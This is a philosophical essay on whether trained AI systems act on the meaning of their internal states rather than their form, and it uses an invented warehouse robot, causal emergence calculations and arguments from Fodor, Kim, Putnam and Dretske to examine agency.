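# Responding to Meaning as a Test of Agency in Trained AI Systems

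## What it means to respond to meaning rather than form

In the ordinary sense, an agent does things for reasons. A woman who walks to the kitchen because she believes there is bread there acts on what her belief is about, while a stone rolling down a hill does not act on anything. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to turn this contrast into a test, by which a system is an agent when its behaviour depends on what its internal states mean and not only on their form or physical make-up. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) defends a version of this idea modelled on living organisms. Trained AI systems are a harder case. Researchers can record and alter their internal states, but disagree about whether those states mean anything and, if they do, whether that meaning affects what the systems do.

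Engineers often use "agent" in a less demanding sense, for any system that takes in information about its environment and performs actions. Even a program that maps each input to an output is an agent in this sense. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper that reviews different kinds and levels of agency, connects the recent surge of interest in AI agents with the ambition, dating back to the 1950s, to build artificial systems with the problem-solving capabilities of humans. A system could have those capabilities, and it could still be unclear whether it responds to meaning rather than form.

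### Vehicle, content, form and physical detail

A *vehicle* is an internal state that carries a content, such as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons or a pattern of numbers in an artificial network. Its *content*, or meaning, is what the vehicle is about or what it represents as being the case, which can be true or false. In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) illustrates the difference with the word "burro", whose letters have one content in Italian (butter) and another in Spanish (donkey). Piccinini thinks that most representations in the brain are accurate to some degree, like maps, rather than simply true or false. Whether the standard is truth or accuracy, a vehicle can fail to meet it.

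The *form* of a vehicle is the type it belongs to for the purposes of a computation, regardless of what the vehicle means. A program that counts letters treats "burro" the same whether it means "butter" in Italian or "donkey" in Spanish. *Physical detail* is the exact state that realises a form on one occasion. In speech, it varies widely with the speaker's pitch, accent and speed. Potter and Mitchell (2025) observe in *Beyond Mechanism* that listeners generally respond to the word someone utters, not to the acoustics of that particular utterance.

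Philosophers often call form "syntax", in a sense that has little to do with grammar. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adopts a version from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which an input's syntax is whichever of its physical properties determine its causal consequences. On this account, inputs that are alike in meaning should share some property that lets the network recognise them as one type and determines how it processes them. In a network that meets this condition, form and meaning vary together, so an observer who sees it treat similar meanings similarly cannot yet tell whether the treatment depends on form or on meaning.

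A *control system* turns signals about its surroundings and its own condition into internal states and uses those states to direct behaviour. Control systems range from simple ones, such as thermostats, to very complex ones, such as nervous systems. Piccinini defines the vehicles of nervous systems, the internal states they use, by their role in control, regardless of what they are physically made of.

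An artificial neural network can also do this work. It consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. Each unit also produces a number that depends on the network's input, called its *activation*. In a *trained network*, a training procedure rather than a programmer has set the weights, adjusting them in many small steps, for instance to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples, to improve its predictions of one part of the data from another, or to increase a reward. The weights normally stay fixed after training.

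### A robot that goes home to recharge

Consider an invented case. A robot carries parcels around a warehouse, and a small trained network controls when it returns to its dock. One unit of the network receives the reading of the battery sensor, a number *c* between 0 (empty) and 1 (full), and computes an activation *h* from it:

*h* = σ(3 − 10*c*)

The −10 is the weight on the connection from the sensor, and the 3 is a constant that training also set. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) compresses any number into the range 0 to 1. *h* rises as the charge falls. When *h* exceeds 0.5, which happens whenever the charge is below 30 per cent, the robot drives to its dock. Otherwise it keeps working.

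When the charge is 25 per cent, *h* is 0.62 and the robot sets off for the dock. An engineer then intervenes by changing *h* directly, leaving the battery and the weights alone. She first raises *h* to 0.81, its normal value at a charge of about 15 per cent, and the robot keeps heading for the dock. She then lowers *h* to 0.31, its normal value at a charge of 38 per cent, and the robot turns round and resumes work, although its battery is still at 25 per cent. So whether the robot docks depends on the type of *h*, above or below the threshold, and not on its exact value.

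The engineer next restores the network and changes something outside it. She replaces the battery sensor with a tyre pressure sensor on the same input, which also gives readings from 0 to 1. The reading happens to be 0.25. The network computes 0.62 and the robot goes home, although its battery may be full. The activation now tracks tyre pressure, but it has the same effect as before.

| What the engineer changes | Sensor on the input | Value of *h* | Type of *h* | What the robot does |
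|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Battery | 0.62 | Above 0.5 | Returns to dock |
| Sets *h* higher | Battery | 0.81 | Above 0.5 | Returns to dock |
| Sets *h* lower | Battery | 0.31 | Below 0.5 | Carries on working |
| Swaps the sensor | Tyre pressure | 0.62 | Above 0.5 | Returns to dock |

The line between form and physical detail depends on what the rest of the system does with the vehicle. Suppose the robot also had a display that converted *h* into a charge reading to the nearest per cent. The values 0.62 and 0.81 would belong to different types for the display, but they belong to the same type for the docking routine. Potter and Mitchell similarly describe receiving neurons in the brain as sorting their input into classes by responding to some differences and ignoring others. There is also detail below the level of *h*, because the robot's chip stores 0.62 as a set of voltages, and slightly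 different voltages would store the same number.

A state can track something without meaning it, so someone could doubt that the sensor swap changes what *h* means. If a state means whatever it currently responds to, then after the swap *h* means that tyre pressure is low. If it means what training kept it for, *h* still means that the battery is low, which is now false. We can avoid this dispute by comparing two robots whose networks have identical weights, one trained from the outset with a battery sensor and the other with a tyre sensor, in a warehouse where the dock has both a charger and an air pump. On either account, *h* means different things in the two robots, yet both go home at 0.62.

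### Ignoring detail and depending on content

Discussions of agency often conflate two claims that this example shows to be distinct. The first is that behaviour is insensitive to physical detail, meaning that many differences in the exact state of a vehicle make no difference to what the system does. The second is that behaviour depends on content, meaning that the system does what it does because of what the vehicle means. The robot's behaviour is plainly insensitive to physical detail, but nothing in the engineer's tests shows that it depends on content. The behaviour stayed the same when what *h* was about changed but *h*'s type did not, so as far as these tests show, the robot responds to form.

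Many neurons fire when enough signals reach them within a short period, whatever the exact timing of each signal, so two differently timed patterns can produce the same response. In their 2022 paper, Potter and Mitchell describe such patterns as meaning the same thing to the receiving neuron, and write that "it is the meaning of the pattern that has causal efficacy". "Meaning" here amounts to having the same effect on a receiver. In that sense, 0.62 and 0.81 mean the same thing to the docking routine, and would do so whichever sensor fed the input. Having the same effect is therefore not enough to make a pattern represent something, truly or falsely.

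Potter and Mitchell offer more than this one step. They list the capacity of many physical states to realise one pattern separately from the history that shaped the system. On their account, meaning comes from that history, because an organism is now sensitive to a pattern if responding to it helped the organism's ancestors survive. Their 2025 paper likewise argues first for sensitivity to patterns and then for meaning. But the case for meaning then depends on the separate argument about history, because evidence that a brain or a network ignores detail is not evidence that it responds to meaning.

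A system that responds to content does not obviously have to be insensitive to detail, either. If the robot's speed fell in exact proportion to *h*, every change in *h* would change its behaviour, but one could still ask whether the robot slows down because of what *h* means.

The direct way to show that behaviour depends on content is to test whether content is a *difference-maker*, a variable that would change the outcome if it changed while everything else stayed fixed. This means varying the content while holding form and detail constant, as in the case of the two robots, and checking whether behaviour changes. Critics of the idea that content is a cause expect every computing system to fail this test, because they think the vehicle alone causes the behaviour. Defenders of the idea reply that the test leaves out the past, since training gave a high *h* its effect on the robot because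 a high *h* was correlated with a low battery.

Piccinini argues that the data in a conventional computer can mean anything or nothing, and that operations suit the meaning of the data only because programmers and users make sure they do. In a network that learns, he says, the same process builds both the representations and the operations on them, so the two fit each other without a programmer's help. After the sensor swap, they no longer fit. With soft tyres and a full battery, the robot makes a pointless trip to the charger, and with firm tyres and a nearly empty battery, it keeps working until it stops in an aisle. So content may help explain why the network's behaviour is *appropriate*, even if it isn't needed to explain how the network produces that behaviour at a given moment. Piccinini does not think that the fit between representations and operations is enough to give a network content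 of its own.

### Three strengths of the criterion

A system is *content-sensitive* if it behaves as it does because of what its internal states mean. Ignoring physical detail is not enough to make a system content-sensitive. The criterion links content sensitivity to agency, and theorists can make this link stronger or weaker.

The most cautious version of the claim is that content sensitivity is *necessary* for agency. Someone who accepts this can add further requirements, such as having goals or being able to learn. On this version, the robot is not an agent if it lacks content sensitivity, however purposeful its trips to the dock may look. Showing that it is content-sensitive would not settle whether it is an agent.

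A different version makes content sensitivity *sufficient* for agency. A trained network could then qualify without a body, a metabolism or any interests of its own. But something that responds to content and is clearly not an agent would refute this version, though not the necessity claim. A brain's visual system might be an example, since it could respond to what its states represent without itself being an agent.

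On the third version, having reasons consists in responding to content. This explains how reasons are connected to meaning, whereas necessity and sufficiency could both hold without explaining it. Potter and Mitchell take this view in their 2022 paper, writing that being a system driven by meaning "just *is* what it is to have reasons", at least in the way that agency needs. The reasons do not have to be conscious, and they expect that most are not.

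This identity claim about reasons does not commit Potter and Mitchell to saying that sensitivity to content is enough for agency. They set out eight conditions and regard each as necessary, but only all eight together are meant to justify calling a system the cause of its actions. The conditions include a history, patterns that many physical states can realise, a physical boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings, activity that starts from within, close integration of the parts, and a point of view from which things go well or badly for the system as a whole. A network might therefore have reasons in their sense but lack agency because it fails to meet another condition. They do not restrict agency to living things, and they treat all eight conditions as matters of degree.

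The choice between these versions affects how people can explain an AI model's behavior. Suppose a user says that a language model refused a request because the request was dangerous. Taken literally, this explanation cites a *motivating reason*, the consideration in light of which an agent acted. If the constitutive claim is right and the refusal depends on the content of the model's states, the explanation could be literally true. If the refusal depends on form alone, and acting for a reason requires more, "dangerous" is a label that people attach to a type of activation. The label can still help people predict what the model will do, but those predictions fail when the form no longer matches the content. For example, a warehouse manager who explains the robot's trips by its low battery will predict them wrongly the day after the sensor swap.

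Agency could also bear on a model's moral status, or whether it matters morally for its own sake. Some philosophers think that having aims which others can frustrate gives a being some claim to moral consideration even without conscious experience, while others think conscious experience is necessary. For those who accept the link with agency, the constitutive claim makes moral status much easier to attain. Potter and Mitchell hold that a food chemical means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors survive, but few people would conclude that bacteria have moral claims on us. Anyone who bases moral status on agency will therefore need to require a more demanding kind of agency, or to use a scale on which a bacterium's agency counts for very little.

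## The argument that patterns, not physical details, cause behaviour

People usually assume that their reasons help to cause what they do. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this because the firing of neurons seems to explain behaviour completely, leaving reasons no causal role. Potter and Mitchell defend the ordinary assumption without supposing that anything non-physical happens in the brain. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) concludes that behaviour is mainly the product of what is meaningful to an organism, not of the physical details that happen to realise that meaning at the time.

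The argument needs two terms. A *microstate* is the exact physical state of a system at a moment. A *macrostate* is a class of microstates that have something in common, such as all the states in which the warehouse robot's activation *h* exceeds 0.5. Potter and Mitchell's "patterns" are macrostates whose members all have the same effect on whatever receives them. Across their 2022 paper and their 2025 paper in the *European Journal of Neuroscience*, the argument goes roughly like this:

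1. Whether a neuron fires depends on its own connections and internal condition, and not only on the signals that reach it.
2. Many microstates of the incoming signals have the same effect on the neuron, so they count as one pattern.
3. Noise at the lowest level means that the exact physical state of the brain does not settle what happens next.
4. So the pattern makes the difference to what the brain does, and the physical detail does not.
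5. Evolution and learning made the brain sensitive to this pattern because of what the pattern means, so meaning drives behaviour.

### Conditions for firing

Potter and Mitchell distinguish two kinds of cause. When a ball breaks a window, the ball is a *producing* cause because it delivers the force. The strength of the glass is a *dependence* cause because the ball would not have broken stronger glass. Neuroscientists can switch chosen neurons on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and switching on one group may reliably make a mouse feed or freeze. Potter and Mitchell think that explaining the behaviour by those neurons alone leaves out the dependence causes.

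We usually ignore the strength of the glass because it is a fixed and familiar property of windows. The corresponding conditions in the brain are harder to ignore because the strengths of connections differ from one neuron to the next and change with learning, attention and recent activity. An observer who knew only which signals were arriving at a neuron could not tell whether it would fire.

The neuroscientist Peter Tse calls these conditions the neuron's criteria for firing, and their influence on behaviour *criterial causation*. He gives an example in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a written discussion with Mitchell and the philosopher Aliya Rumana. Someone tries to think of a woman politician, and Margaret Thatcher comes to mind. If we could rewind the universe to when the criterion was set, Angela Merkel might come to mind instead. The criterion limits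 the possible outcomes but doesn't determine which of them occurs.

Trained networks also have criteria in this sense. At 40 per cent charge, the warehouse robot has an *h* of 0.27 and keeps working. If an engineer raises the constant in the formula for *h* from 3 to 5, *h* is 0.73 at the same charge and the robot goes home. The constant is therefore a difference-maker, although it sends no signal. The main difference from the brain is that a network's weights normally stay fixed after training, while connections between neurons can change within milliseconds. But in a larger network, signals from other units can shift the point at which a unit responds, so a network's criteria can vary with context too.

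Rumana objects to calling criteria causes. She regards them as relationships between a neuron's structure and its function, which explain what the neuron is able to do. A firing is an event, and she thinks it is misleading to group the two together. Her objection is partly about the word "cause", and the rest of the argument can hold even if she is right, since it requires only that behaviour depends on the criteria. Potter and Mitchell's description of the receiving neuron as "interpreting" its inputs is a bigger problem, because it suggests that meaning is already involved. The premise supports only the claim that the neuron responds to some inputs and not to others, which is also true of the robot's docking routine.

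### Many microstates and a noisy brain

The second premise holds for groups of neurons as well as for single ones. Neurons in a group excite and inhibit one another, which limits the group to a small number of recurring patterns out of the enormous number its members could in principle produce. Neuroscientists call these stable patterns *attractor states*. A group downstream may respond only to some features of the pattern, regardless of other details of the individual neurons. Potter and Mitchell add that the detailed activity behind a pattern can drift over time. If so, a description of today's microstate may do little to explain the animal's behaviour next month, even if that behaviour is the same.

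Potter and Mitchell make two arguments for noise. In the 2022 paper, they appeal to quantum mechanics, whose equations give only probabilities for what a physical system will do next. In the 2025 paper, they rely more on the randomness of molecular processes in and between neurons. In both, they conclude that the microstate does not fix the outcome. They call this openness "causal slack", a phrase borrowed from the physicist George Ellis, and they think that the organisation of the brain determines what the microstate leaves open.

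This step is weaker than it looks, because an outcome can be open while its probability is fixed. Suppose the exact state of a woman's brain gives her a 70 per cent chance of reaching for the bread. If the pattern in her brain makes bread-reaching more likely, the 70 per cent already includes that contribution, because the pattern is part of the exact state. To contribute anything further, the pattern would have to change a probability that the laws of physics had already fixed.

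Potter and Mitchell say that indeterminacy is necessary for higher-level causation but not sufficient. On their view, the structure that natural selection and learning have built makes it useful. But that structure is itself a physical arrangement, so a complete description of the microstate would include it. Indeterminacy prevents anyone from predicting behaviour with certainty from the microstate, but it does not show that anything other than the microstate helps cause the behaviour.

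### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that a system's physical state alone causes its behaviour. Potter and Mitchell quote him asking why the physical basis of a higher-level property cannot displace that property as the cause of its supposed effects. The argument starts from two claims. The first is that a system's physical state fixes all of its higher-level properties, so these cannot change unless something physical changes. The second is that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A bodily movement therefore already has a sufficient cause in the brain's physical state, and a belief or a pattern could be a further cause only if the movement had two separate sufficient causes. This can happen, as when two bullets hit a man at the same instant and either would have killed him, but it is hard to believe that it happens every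 time anyone does anything.

An *h* value of 0.62 is enough to send the robot home. *h* is also above 0.5, but only because it is 0.62. On Kim's reasoning, the value 0.62 already causes the robot to return, and "above 0.5" is just a less precise way of describing that value.

Potter and Mitchell reply that this treats every cause as a producing cause. They prefer the account of a cause as a difference-maker, which they take from Christian List and Peter Menzies, James Woodward, and others. On this account, if a macrostate A causes an outcome X, then X should not occur when A is absent. Suppose A is realised on this occasion by the microstate A′. Without A′, the system might have been in A″ or A‴, which also realise A, and X would still have occurred. X fails to occur only when the change takes the system out of A, so X depends on A and not on which microstate realises it.

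The philosopher Stephen Yablo calls this requirement *proportionality*, meaning that a cause should contain enough detail to account for its effect and no more. "*h* was 0.62" is too detailed, since 0.81 would also have sent the robot home. "*h* was between 0 and 1" is not detailed enough, since that is also true when the robot carries on working. "*h* was above 0.5" is proportional to the effect.

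The reply is good, but it has limits. The question of what would have happened if *h* had not been 0.62 has no definite answer until we specify another value. If *h* had been 0.81, the robot would still have gone home, but if it had been 0.31, it would not. Near the threshold, even a tiny change can matter, since the robot goes home when *h* is 0.501 but not when it is 0.499. Physical detail therefore makes a difference in some comparisons, and the pattern is a better explanation of why the robot went home but not the only correct one.

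Testing for a difference-maker also raises the problem of what to hold fixed, because nobody can move *h* from above 0.5 to below it while keeping its exact value the same. Defenders of higher-level causes therefore have to let the microstate vary. Interventionists, who define causes by what would happen under interventions, disagree about whether higher-level causes are acceptable. In *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016) explain how this disagreement affects brain research. On Woodward's version of interventionism, an experiment can show that a change in someone's mental state caused a change in her brain. On the philosopher Michael Baumgartner's version, only experiments that stimulate the brain and observe the mental effects support causal conclusions.

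Kim's followers could also grant everything in the reply and say that they were asking about production all along, in which case the two sides are answering different questions. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls takes a position between them. In *Mind Causality* (2021), he proposes that causation operates within levels of description but not between them. On his view, neural and mental events happen at the same time and are one computation described at different levels, so neither causes the other. Someone who agrees with Rolls can explain behaviour at the level of patterns, but cannot say that a thought acts on neurons. Potter and Mitchell say something like this when they argue for "top-down causation" from a mental or cognitive level to the neural levels below.

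### Effective information in a system with four states

Potter and Mitchell also claim that patterns contain more "effective information" about a system's future than any detailed microstate, because patterns average out the noise. If this is right, the pattern is more than a summary of the detail, and the exclusion argument is weaker.

The measure comes from a theory of *causal emergence*, on which a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a complete one. In this theory, as Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, sets it out, an experimenter puts the system into each of its *n* possible states equally often and records what follows. The effective information, EI, measures how much, on average, the choice of starting state affects the next state:

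EI = (1/*n*) Σ *D*(*effects of state i* ‖ *average effects*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how far one set of probabilities departs from another. To calculate it, one divides each possible next state's probability after state *i* by its average probability, takes the base-2 logarithm of each result, and averages these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities after state *i*. If every starting state leads to the same mixture of next states, EI is zero.

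Now take a system with four states. If it is in state 1, 2 or 3, its next state is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. If it is in state 4, it always stays there.

The experimenter starts the system in each state a quarter of the time. State 1 then comes up next with a probability of 3/4 × 1/3, which is 1/4, and so do states 2 and 3. State 4 comes up only when the system starts there, which is also 1/4. So the average effects are 1/4 for each state. After a start in state 1, each of the three possible next states has a probability of 1/3 in place of 1/4, and the divergence is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The same holds for states 2 and 3. After a start in state 4, the next state is certain, and the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

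EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can next group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and leave state 4 by itself as B. Each group always leads to itself. The experimenter starts the system in each group half the time, so each group also comes next half the time. Knowing the starting group raises the probability of the group that follows from an average of 1/2 to 1, which gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The effective information has risen from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, even though the grouping discards information about the individual states.

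Hoel compares this with an error-correcting code, which gets a message through a noisy channel by using only signals that the receiver can reliably tell apart. Movement among states 1, 2 and 3 is pure noise, which grouping them removes. He also splits effective information into two factors. *Size* is the most information that a system with that many states could carry, and *effectiveness* is the share of this maximum that the system achieves. Grouping the four states into two reduces size from 2 bits to 1 but raises effectiveness from about 41 per cent to 100 per cent.

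### Which interventions count as equally likely

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the gain comes from normalisation. The calculation compares two different experiments. The first starts the system in each of the four states equally often, so it starts in group A three quarters of the time and in group B one quarter of the time. The second starts it in each of the two groups equally often, so it starts in state 4, the only state in group B, half the time.

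Aaronson argues that a fair comparison should use the same experiment at both levels. The gain then disappears, whichever experiment we choose:

| Experiment | Chance of starting in state 1, 2 or 3 | Chance of starting in state 4 | EI with four states | EI with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state equally often | 1/4 each | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each group equally often | 1/6 each | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

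Hoel compares the 0.81 in the top row with the 1 in the bottom row. Aaronson argues more generally that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, but not the reverse, so knowing the exact state can never make someone worse at predicting the future.

The size of the gain also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the noisy part of the system. In Hoel's generalisation of the example, all states but one mix at random. EI is about 0.55 bits with eight states and about 0.01 bits with a thousand, but it is always 1 bit when the states are put into two groups. The gain grows only because more noisy states are counted as equally likely.

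Treating states as equally likely has some justification. Hoel likens it to a randomised trial, and *Flickering Emergences* explains that a flat distribution imitates an experiment, so the states a system visits most often do not bias the result. This is a good reason to use a flat distribution at one level, but it does not explain why one should compare results from two distributions that disagree with each other. Hoel answered in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism reflected a misunderstanding of his theory. Aaronson read an earlier reply from Hoel and stood by his objection.

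Later work makes the theory less dependent on the flat distribution. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, discuss several ways to weight interventions, including by how often the system visits each state when left alone. *Consilience in Causation* reports gains at the coarser level for more than a dozen measures of causation, under many assumptions. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) acknowledges that the original theory needed the flat distribution to detect emergence at all. The new version scores how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. It does not need the flat distribution, and can find gains even with observed frequencies at both levels.

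The four-state system helps explain how these results can be consistent with Aaronson's point. In the bottom row of the table, both descriptions carry 1 bit. But the four-state description could have carried 2 bits, so its effectiveness is 50 per cent, while the two-group description's is 100 per cent. The coarse description has more reliable causal relationships, even though the fine one predicts at least as much. *Quantifying emergent complexity* therefore separates causation from prediction: in theory, someone could predict a thermostat's reading from all the particles in the room, but this would be a poor way to understand what causes the reading.

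That is a reasonable claim about explanation, and it fits well with proportionality. It is less useful against Kim, who can agree that the coarse description explains better and still deny that it adds a cause. A gain in effective information also does not show that the grouped states are interchangeable. In another of Hoel's examples, grouping seven states raises effective information even though their effects differ from one another. Potter and Mitchell's patterns are supposed to consist of microstates that are causally equivalent within the system, so such a group would not be a pattern in their sense.

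### The same premises on digital hardware

Engineers design digital chips so that noise almost never affects the result of a computation. Given the same weights and input, a trained network computes the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences that can arise when a chip adds numbers in a different order. A language model can give different answers to the same question, usually because a separate step picks each word at random according to the probabilities the network computes. This step often uses a pseudorandom procedure that would repeat exactly if it started from the same number.

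The noise premise therefore fails for trained networks if it means that randomness regularly leaves the outcome open. If it means only that the underlying physics is indeterministic, it holds for a chip, but also for a stone, since Potter and Mitchell say that the lowest level does not fix the next state of any system. An engineer could leave the warehouse robot's docking decision open by letting a source of true randomness affect it, but that would bring the robot no closer to having a reason to dock.

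The difference-making premise does not depend on noise. Even if its arithmetic is perfectly repeatable, the robot will still go home at both 0.62 and 0.81 and keep working at 0.31. Causal emergence does not depend on noise either. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Different states of the network often lead to the same next state, and grouping states raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3.

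The robot also shows that a system can ignore detail without a gain in effective information. Suppose the engineer feeds the network each whole-number charge from 0 to 99 per cent equally often. Thirty of these readings send the robot home and 70 do not, so the reading carries 0.88 bits about what the robot does. If she groups the readings into "below 30 per cent" and "30 per cent or above" and treats the two groups as equally likely, the figure rises to 1 bit. Now suppose she sets *h* directly to one of 100 evenly spaced values, half of them above 0.5. The figure is 1 bit whether or not she groups the values. The docking routine ignores detail in both cases, but grouping raises the figure only in the first, because there it changes how she weights the readings.

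The parts of the argument that concern criteria, patterns and difference-making apply to trained networks with little change, but they also apply to much simpler things. Suppose an AND gate treats any voltage above 2 volts as a 1 and any below 0.8 volts as a 0. It has criteria, since its wiring determines which inputs produce a 1. Its patterns have many realisations, since 3.1 and 3.4 volts have the same effect. The pattern is the difference-maker, since the output changes only when an input crosses from one range to the other. Potter and Mitchell themselves mention neurons whose connections make them work like AND or OR gates.

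They also use computers to support their case. A program is abstract and could run on many kinds of machine, yet it constrains what the electrons in a particular machine do. The computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta calls this "liminal causation", meaning causation on the border between the abstract and the concrete. The comparison helps to show that there is nothing unscientific about patterns having effects, but little follows from this about agency. Hardly anyone thinks that an AND gate has reasons, and it would produce the same output whether a 1 on its input stood for a low battery or an open door.

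Potter and Mitchell could correctly answer that a gate fails several of their other conditions for agency. But they would then be relying on those conditions, rather than the argument about patterns, to separate agents from gates.

### The step from patterns to meaning

The remaining step in the argument is that patterns have their effects because of what they mean. Whether this step adds anything depends on what "meaning" is, and Potter and Mitchell's work contains two accounts of it.

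In the Transmitter discussion, Mitchell says that the meaning of a pattern "just is the causal effects it has" in the system. This makes meaning easy to study, since researchers can find out which patterns a group of neurons responds to and how. But if a pattern's meaning is its effects, then the claim that it has those effects because of its meaning is trivial. A 1 on the input of an AND gate would also have a meaning in this sense.

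The other answer, which the two papers develop, is that a pattern gets its meaning from the organism's history. This is more informative, because a pattern's past is different from its present effects. Potter and Mitchell (2025) also distinguish two kinds of meaning that history can produce. A lamprey swims away from a large looming shadow and towards a small moving object. They call the meaning here *pragmatic*, because it lies in how well the response suits the stimulus. In more complex animals, an internal state can indicate that something is the case without requiring any particular action, and the rest of the nervous system can use it in many ways. They call this meaning *semantic*. If the robot's *h* has a meaning at all, it is pragmatic, because the robot can use it only to decide whether to go home.

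The Transmitter describes a learning experiment in which an animal learns that a tone signals a reward, and approaches when it hears the tone. The experimenters then pair the tone with punishment, and the animal learns to avoid it. The auditory cortex sends the same signals as before, but the tone's meaning and the animal's behaviour have both changed.

The example shows that the same signal can have different effects in an animal with a different past. But relearning also changed the animal's brain, and a critic can say that this physical change explains the new behaviour without reference to meaning. The two robots with identical weights avoid this problem, since only the meaning of *h* differs between them, but they behave alike. Potter and Mitchell can reply that training was a different *structuring cause* in each robot, meaning the past process that made a high *h* send the robot home.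 On this account, the meaning of *h* helps explain how each robot got its wiring, but the wiring would now send either robot home whatever *h* had meant.

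## The argument that content makes no difference to computation

The two robots with identical weights behave alike, although *h* means that the battery is low in one and that the tyres are soft in the other. Some philosophers think that every system that computes is like this, and that the human brain is such a system. If they are right, nobody has ever walked to the kitchen because of what a belief was about, and nothing is content-sensitive. Their argument has four premises:

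1. Computations over a system's internal states produce its behaviour.
2. Computation responds only to the form of those states.
3. What a state means depends partly on its history and surroundings, so two states can share a form and differ in content.
4. A property of an internal state can affect behaviour only if computation responds to it.

It follows that content does not affect behaviour. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call this the *sensitivity argument* because it starts from the claim that computation is not sensitive to content and concludes that content is causally irrelevant. They think this inference fails.

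### The formality condition

The second premise comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the *formality condition* in 1980. It holds that a computational process has access only to the non-semantic properties of the representations it works on. *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* (Figdor, 2008) quotes Fodor's comparison of a symbol with a key. The form of a symbol might determine its causes and effects much as the geometry of a key determines which locks it will open.

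Fodor still took meaning seriously, since he thought that people do act on beliefs and desires and that computers show how a physical thing could do so. For example, one rule of logic lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A machine can apply this rule by matching only the shapes of the symbols, with no access to what A and B mean. Its conclusions will still be true whenever its premises are, because logicians designed the rule to preserve truth.

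In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer draws the harsher conclusion that for computers and brains alike "it's pure syntax all the way down to the level of physical implementation". Part of his case is that mathematicians define a computation as a procedure that a machine or a person can follow without knowing what the symbols mean. For example, a simple machine can check whether strings of symbols obey a grammar, although the symbols stand for nothing. A program that computes "or" when 1 stands for true and 0 for false will compute "and" if we swap those meanings, even though its steps stay the same.

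Schweizer concludes that content is at most a gloss that human theorists add from outside. If content seems to affect what a system does, he says, the effect comes from something in the system's form that encodes that content. He holds that neural networks can compute only what a conventional computer can, so training would give him no reason to exempt a network from this conclusion.

Fred Dretske's example of a soprano illustrates the same point. Her high note shatters a glass, which would have broken even if the words she sang had meant something else or nothing at all. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes a plainer comparison of Dretske's, in which a belief's content is as irrelevant to its effects as a brick's having come from Hoboken is to its breaking a window. Dretske raised this worry in order to answer it.

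### Twin Earth

The third premise rests largely on a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth who is identical to him, ignoring the water in their bodies. When Oscar thinks about what he calls "water", his thought is about H₂O, while his double's thought is about XYZ. Nothing inside either of them accounts for this difference, and they behave in the same way.

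The surroundings that help determine what a thought is about can include other people. Lalor adapts an argument by Tyler Burge about a man called Theo, who wants to buy briquettes for his grill but does not know that they are made of compressed coal dust. His desire is still about briquettes because he relies on a community that uses the word for them. In a community that used the word for something else, a man with the same brain would want something else.

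Stephen Stich concluded from such cases that only properties fixed by a person's current internal physical state matter to a psychological explanation of what the person does. Schweizer accepts this principle, which Stich called the principle of autonomy. Oscar and his double do not differ in any such property. Gaukroger describes the reasoning in *Why broad content can't influence behaviour*. One keeps a person's internal properties the same, varies the person's relations to the world, and asks whether behaviour would ever vary. People who think it would not conclude that those relations have no power over behaviour.

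Figdor separates two easily confused arguments. The argument from Twin Earth threatens only *wide* content, which depends on a thinker's surroundings. Oscar and his double could still share a *narrow* content, such as "the clear liquid that comes out of taps", in which case they would mean the same thing and do the same thing. The argument from the formality condition threatens every kind of content, because if computation responds only to form, narrow content has no more influence than wide content.

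Ned Block presented the difficulty as a paradox. The content of a thought seems relevant to what the thinker does, and that content seems to be the meaning of some internal representation. Yet the brain's processors seem to respond to the form of representations and not to their meaning. Fodor tried to accept all three claims. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes his project as an attempt to reconcile computation with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations to the world. He proposed that psychological laws are stated in terms of content, while the computations that carry out those laws are specified only in terms of form. This gives content a place in explanations but leaves open what it contributes when the computations run.

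John Searle's Chinese Room argument is about whether a system has content, whereas the sensitivity argument is about whether content has effects, so one can accept either and reject the other. Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for arranging Chinese characters so well that people outside took his written answers for those of a Chinese speaker. He would still understand no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because form does not suffice for content.

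### Meaning as a cause of the wiring

Dretske's answer was to look for the influence of meaning in the past. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the *triggering cause* of the ring. The electrician's work is a *structuring cause*, since it explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than, say, turning on a light. Learning can also make such connections. Suppose a certain state usually occurs in a young bird's brain when a hawk is overhead, and experience connects this state to fleeing because the state goes with hawks. The state's relation to hawks then helps to explain why it now makes the bird flee.

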